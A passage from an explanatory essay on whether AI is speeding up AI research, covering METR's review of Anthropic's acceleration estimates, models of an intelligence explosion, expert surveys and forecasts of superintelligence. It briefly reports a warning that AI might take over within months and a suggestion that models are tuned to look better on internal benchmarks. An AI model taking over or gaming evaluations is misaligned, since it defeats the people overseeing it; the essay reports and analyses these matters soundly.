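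Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September that better AI has not led to ever faster progress. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, despite large gains elsewhere. Naam has also questioned Anthropic's scores. The post on Mythos Preview suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make them look better there than in Epoch's tests. It also reports that Naam had used Claude to adjust the model's score for comparison.

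METR's assessment weakens Naam's case but does not refute it. METR saw a year of faster progress that included models he could not have known about. However, its finding is about well-specified tasks, and AI could improve at those twice as fast while making little progress on the open-ended work that real research requires, which is also where agents have done worst in experiments.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

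Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for signs that AI is dramatically accelerating research, so the company has to estimate the speed-up. METR (2026) criticised its first attempt this year, in the risk report of February 2026, for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and for counting a missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all the research itself. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

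In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

The private version of the same report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was an acceleration of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two times. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that telling the public the figure was roughly two would have been more informative.

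METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, and concludes that those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

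Anthropic revisited the question when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but found no sustained doubling. METR's later estimate of 1.9 makes that conclusion doubtful, because the newest models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Still, METR's interval includes both 1.5 and 2, so its benchmark data alone do not prove Anthropic wrong.

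Part of the disagreement arises because "twice" refers to two different comparisons. Anthropic's statement in August compared its research with what the same staff would have achieved without AI. METR's benchmark estimate compares progress now with progress before October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI and the company had fewer people. Either figure could therefore be above two while the other is below it.

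### Why a doubled pace does not sustain itself

If the pace of progress doubles, it could simply stay at the new level. Suppose a company used to gain 14 ECI points a year and gains 28 in the first year after a speed-up. The next table shows two ways its progress could continue.

| Years after the speed-up | Total gain if the pace stays doubled | Total gain if the pace doubles again each year |
|---|---|---|
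| 1 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 56 | 84 |
| 3 | 84 | 196 |

After one year the totals are identical, and METR had only about a year of data from after October 2025. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would fit the right-hand column better. But a few months of data from a handful of models are not enough to tell the two apart.

Even a pace that kept rising would not by itself show self-sustaining acceleration, which has to continue without extra people or computing power. Anthropic was hiring throughout, and its training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. If Anthropic had held staff and compute constant, AI would have had to replace what their growth contributed before it could speed anything up.

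Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration allows for this. It requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each extra ECI point. METR published no figure that outsiders could compare with that 15%, though the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might have helped.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". As long as those parts need people, the AI's extra work can achieve only a limited amount. If AI took over the remaining parts, Davidson and Houlden's model of a fully automated company would become relevant, and research could go far more than twice as fast as before.

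METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most worrying part of its assessment, because such shortages could end an acceleration early. It is also one of the parts that METR trusts least. The team changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, and admits that it may have missed important ones. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026), who runs the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, nevertheless considers the overall finding significant. He emphasises the lack of obvious bottlenecks but cautions that the results may not apply to more complex work.

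### What benchmark gains leave out

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a language model can grade, to "messy" ones that are harder to define. METR also found cases in which AECI scores had grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, so the benchmarks may not always exaggerate those effects.

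Even if the acceleration extended to messy tasks, it would be little evidence about whether AI could exceed humans by as much as humans exceed worms. People wrote the benchmark problems and decided what counts as a correct answer, so a model can solve them all faster than any person without doing anything people could not understand. Once a model gets full marks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a far more capable one. Models are already approaching full marks on Anthropic's benchmarks.

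A faster pace also doesn't change how capable AI would eventually become. If current methods can produce only a very good engineer, Anthropic would reach that limit in half the time. Testing whether AI can go much further would require problems that the best human experts cannot solve and a way to check the answers.

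## What experts and forecasters expect

No benchmark yet measures how far AI could surpass the best human experts, so any answer now rests partly on expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than measurement. No machine has yet passed the human level in every field, so experts have had no chance to learn from earlier mistakes about what happens next.

### What would follow human-level AI

Most surveys ask only when AI will match people. Since 2016, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has also asked what would happen after that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers to judge the argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that in under five years this loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent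 gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

Respondents also estimated the chance of two developments within two years and within thirty years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates are below.

| Development | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
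| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, but only about 300 answered each of these questions. The medians hardly moved in seven years, even though GPT-4 came out and researchers brought forward their date for human-level AI by more than a decade. Perhaps respondents think the argument depends on logic that new models don't affect. Or perhaps 10%, 20% and 80% are round numbers people give when they can't work out an answer. Respondents also disagree widely. In the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the middle half of answers on the chance of vastly better machines within two years ranged from 1% to 25%.

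In every edition of the survey, respondents thought explosive technological progress was more likely than machines vastly superior to humans. These answers are consistent if a huge number of roughly human-level machines could transform technology.

In an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how likely it was that, within thirty years of human-level AI, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The answers depended heavily on the group surveyed, with a median of 90% among people from a conference on artificial general intelligence and 50% among researchers from a list of the hundred most cited in AI. People who choose to work on general intelligence probably believed in it beforehand.

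These questions all concern a level of intelligence far below the one implied by the comparison with worms, since a machine could be vastly better than people at every profession and still do work that people could understand.

### Dates for human-level AI and superintelligence

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. For the automation of every occupation, however, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably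 under-represented.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported later dates in June 2026. It asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not about superintelligence. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

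Polls about the arrival of superintelligence itself have been small. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni sent to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. None of those who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, 67.5% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 6% thought it already existed, so researchers don't agree on what would count as superintelligence.

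### A paper by 22 authors

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave the idea of an intelligence explosion some unusually prominent support. Their paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks. Another is Yoshua Bengio, who once suggested that AI research might run into a wall of complexity.

In their version of the improvement loop, AI systems act as a vastly enlarged research workforce. To estimate its size, they start from the text that OpenAI's computers can generate, about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing gives

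10<sup>13</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they conclude that one company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match those researchers and cost no more to run than today's. It also uses all the computing power that OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers.

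Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations are based on time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. If the best models managed 16 hours in March 2026, they were five doublings away from about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. One doubling every five months would be enough to meet the mid-2028 date, and recent doublings have been faster. But time horizons come from tasks with a clear test of success, which many research projects lack.

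They also calculate how quickly software would improve once AI did all the research. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research average *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality would make progress 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

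A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep that figure below two. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power was growing quickly in the same period, which may have inflated the estimated return to research. With *λ* at 0.6 and the same ratio of *λ* to *β*, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, and with a ratio below 1 it would never happen.

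Most of their reasons why there might be no explosion also appear in the economic models: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't take over, and slow training runs. If experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. After 2028, the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace. They found no direct evidence on how much slow training runs would matter, and no good data on which tasks AI would remain unable to do.

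The paper adds that even superhuman machines might not speed up technology much if they had to wait for experiments, materials and permits. It argues for preparing for an intelligence explosion but does not claim that one is certain.

### A forecast that moved twice

The AI Futures Project, a group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes more precise predictions. Its April 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. By December the group's model forecast superintelligence in July 2034. Isshiki explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new model allowed for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres.

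The group then brought its dates forward again because METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group's members now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that occurred only about a 4% chance.

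Others changed their views too. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks that many should have changed their minds months earlier.

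The AI Futures forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single reason they changed their dates, so not all of these forecasts are independent of that report. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, the forecasters' new dates are probably too early as well.

### Two sceptics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks large language models are no viable path to human-level intelligence, a view he repeated in September 2026. He does expect machines to surpass people eventually, by other methods. Text, he argues, teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in two million bytes a second through the eyes. That makes

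16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes,

about as much as all the text used to train a large model. The comparison may flatter the child's data, since the brain discards nearly everything the senses take in. LeCun's argument also applies better to robots than to programmers. An AI system could get much better at AI research without knowing how to load a dishwasher, so he could be right about human-level intelligence and still see a narrow acceleration.

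Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed "AI 2027" as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. He has long argued that neural networks fail on problems too unlike their training data, and that AI will have to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Progress on many benchmarks has since contradicted him, but the unreliability he complains about remains. In 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, the reviewer of Bostrom's book, that by the end of 2027 AI would not manage eight of ten difficult tasks, including writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize.

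### How the forecasts have fared

Company leaders have tended to predict early dates. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That prediction was wrong, because the best models still failed at much of what ordinary office workers do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that is still a year away.

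Survey respondents have more often underestimated AI progress. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Etzioni's respondents, however, were right that ten years would pass without superintelligence.

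Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021 he published a description of the next five years of AI, and *Introducing AI 2027* judges it basically reasonable up to early 2025. He predicted American chip restrictions and AI winning at the board game Diplomacy years later than they happened, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. A volunteer on "AI 2027" wrote the post, so its assessment is not neutral. Kokotajlo was right about a period of fairly steady improvement, but predicting when steady improvement will turn into an intelligence explosion is a different skill that nobody has had a chance to demonstrate.

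### Which route will come first, and which should

In 2014 Bostrom judged that AI would probably reach superintelligence before any human route did, and that judgement has held up well. He did not expect brain emulation within about fifteen years, because it needed several technologies that nobody had developed, which is still the case.

Some of the people most afraid of machine superintelligence want to enhance humans first. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI and has suggested making people more intelligent instead, so that they could work out how to build safe machines. Bostrom argued that greater intelligence should help more with safety than with AI research in general. His reason was that engineers usually learn from failures, but a failure with a superintelligent machine might leave no chance to try again, so making one safe depends unusually heavily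 on foresight. Cleverer people would probably speed up both kinds of work, however, and a high IQ does not guarantee good intentions.

The usual objection to enhancement is that it is too slow. A child born in 2028 after embryo selection will turn 25 in 2053, eleven years after the AI Impacts date for human-level AI and three years after the Forecasting Research Institute's. With present methods, selection would also raise that child's IQ by only a few points. The objection is decisive unless AI development stops or slows for decades, which is why Yudkowsky proposes halting it first.

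AI might also arrive first and then speed up the human routes. Chan and colleagues speculate that AI systems could help develop implants that let people think and coordinate much faster. Such implants would have to overcome the brain's slowness, and the machines that designed them would already be ahead of people by then.
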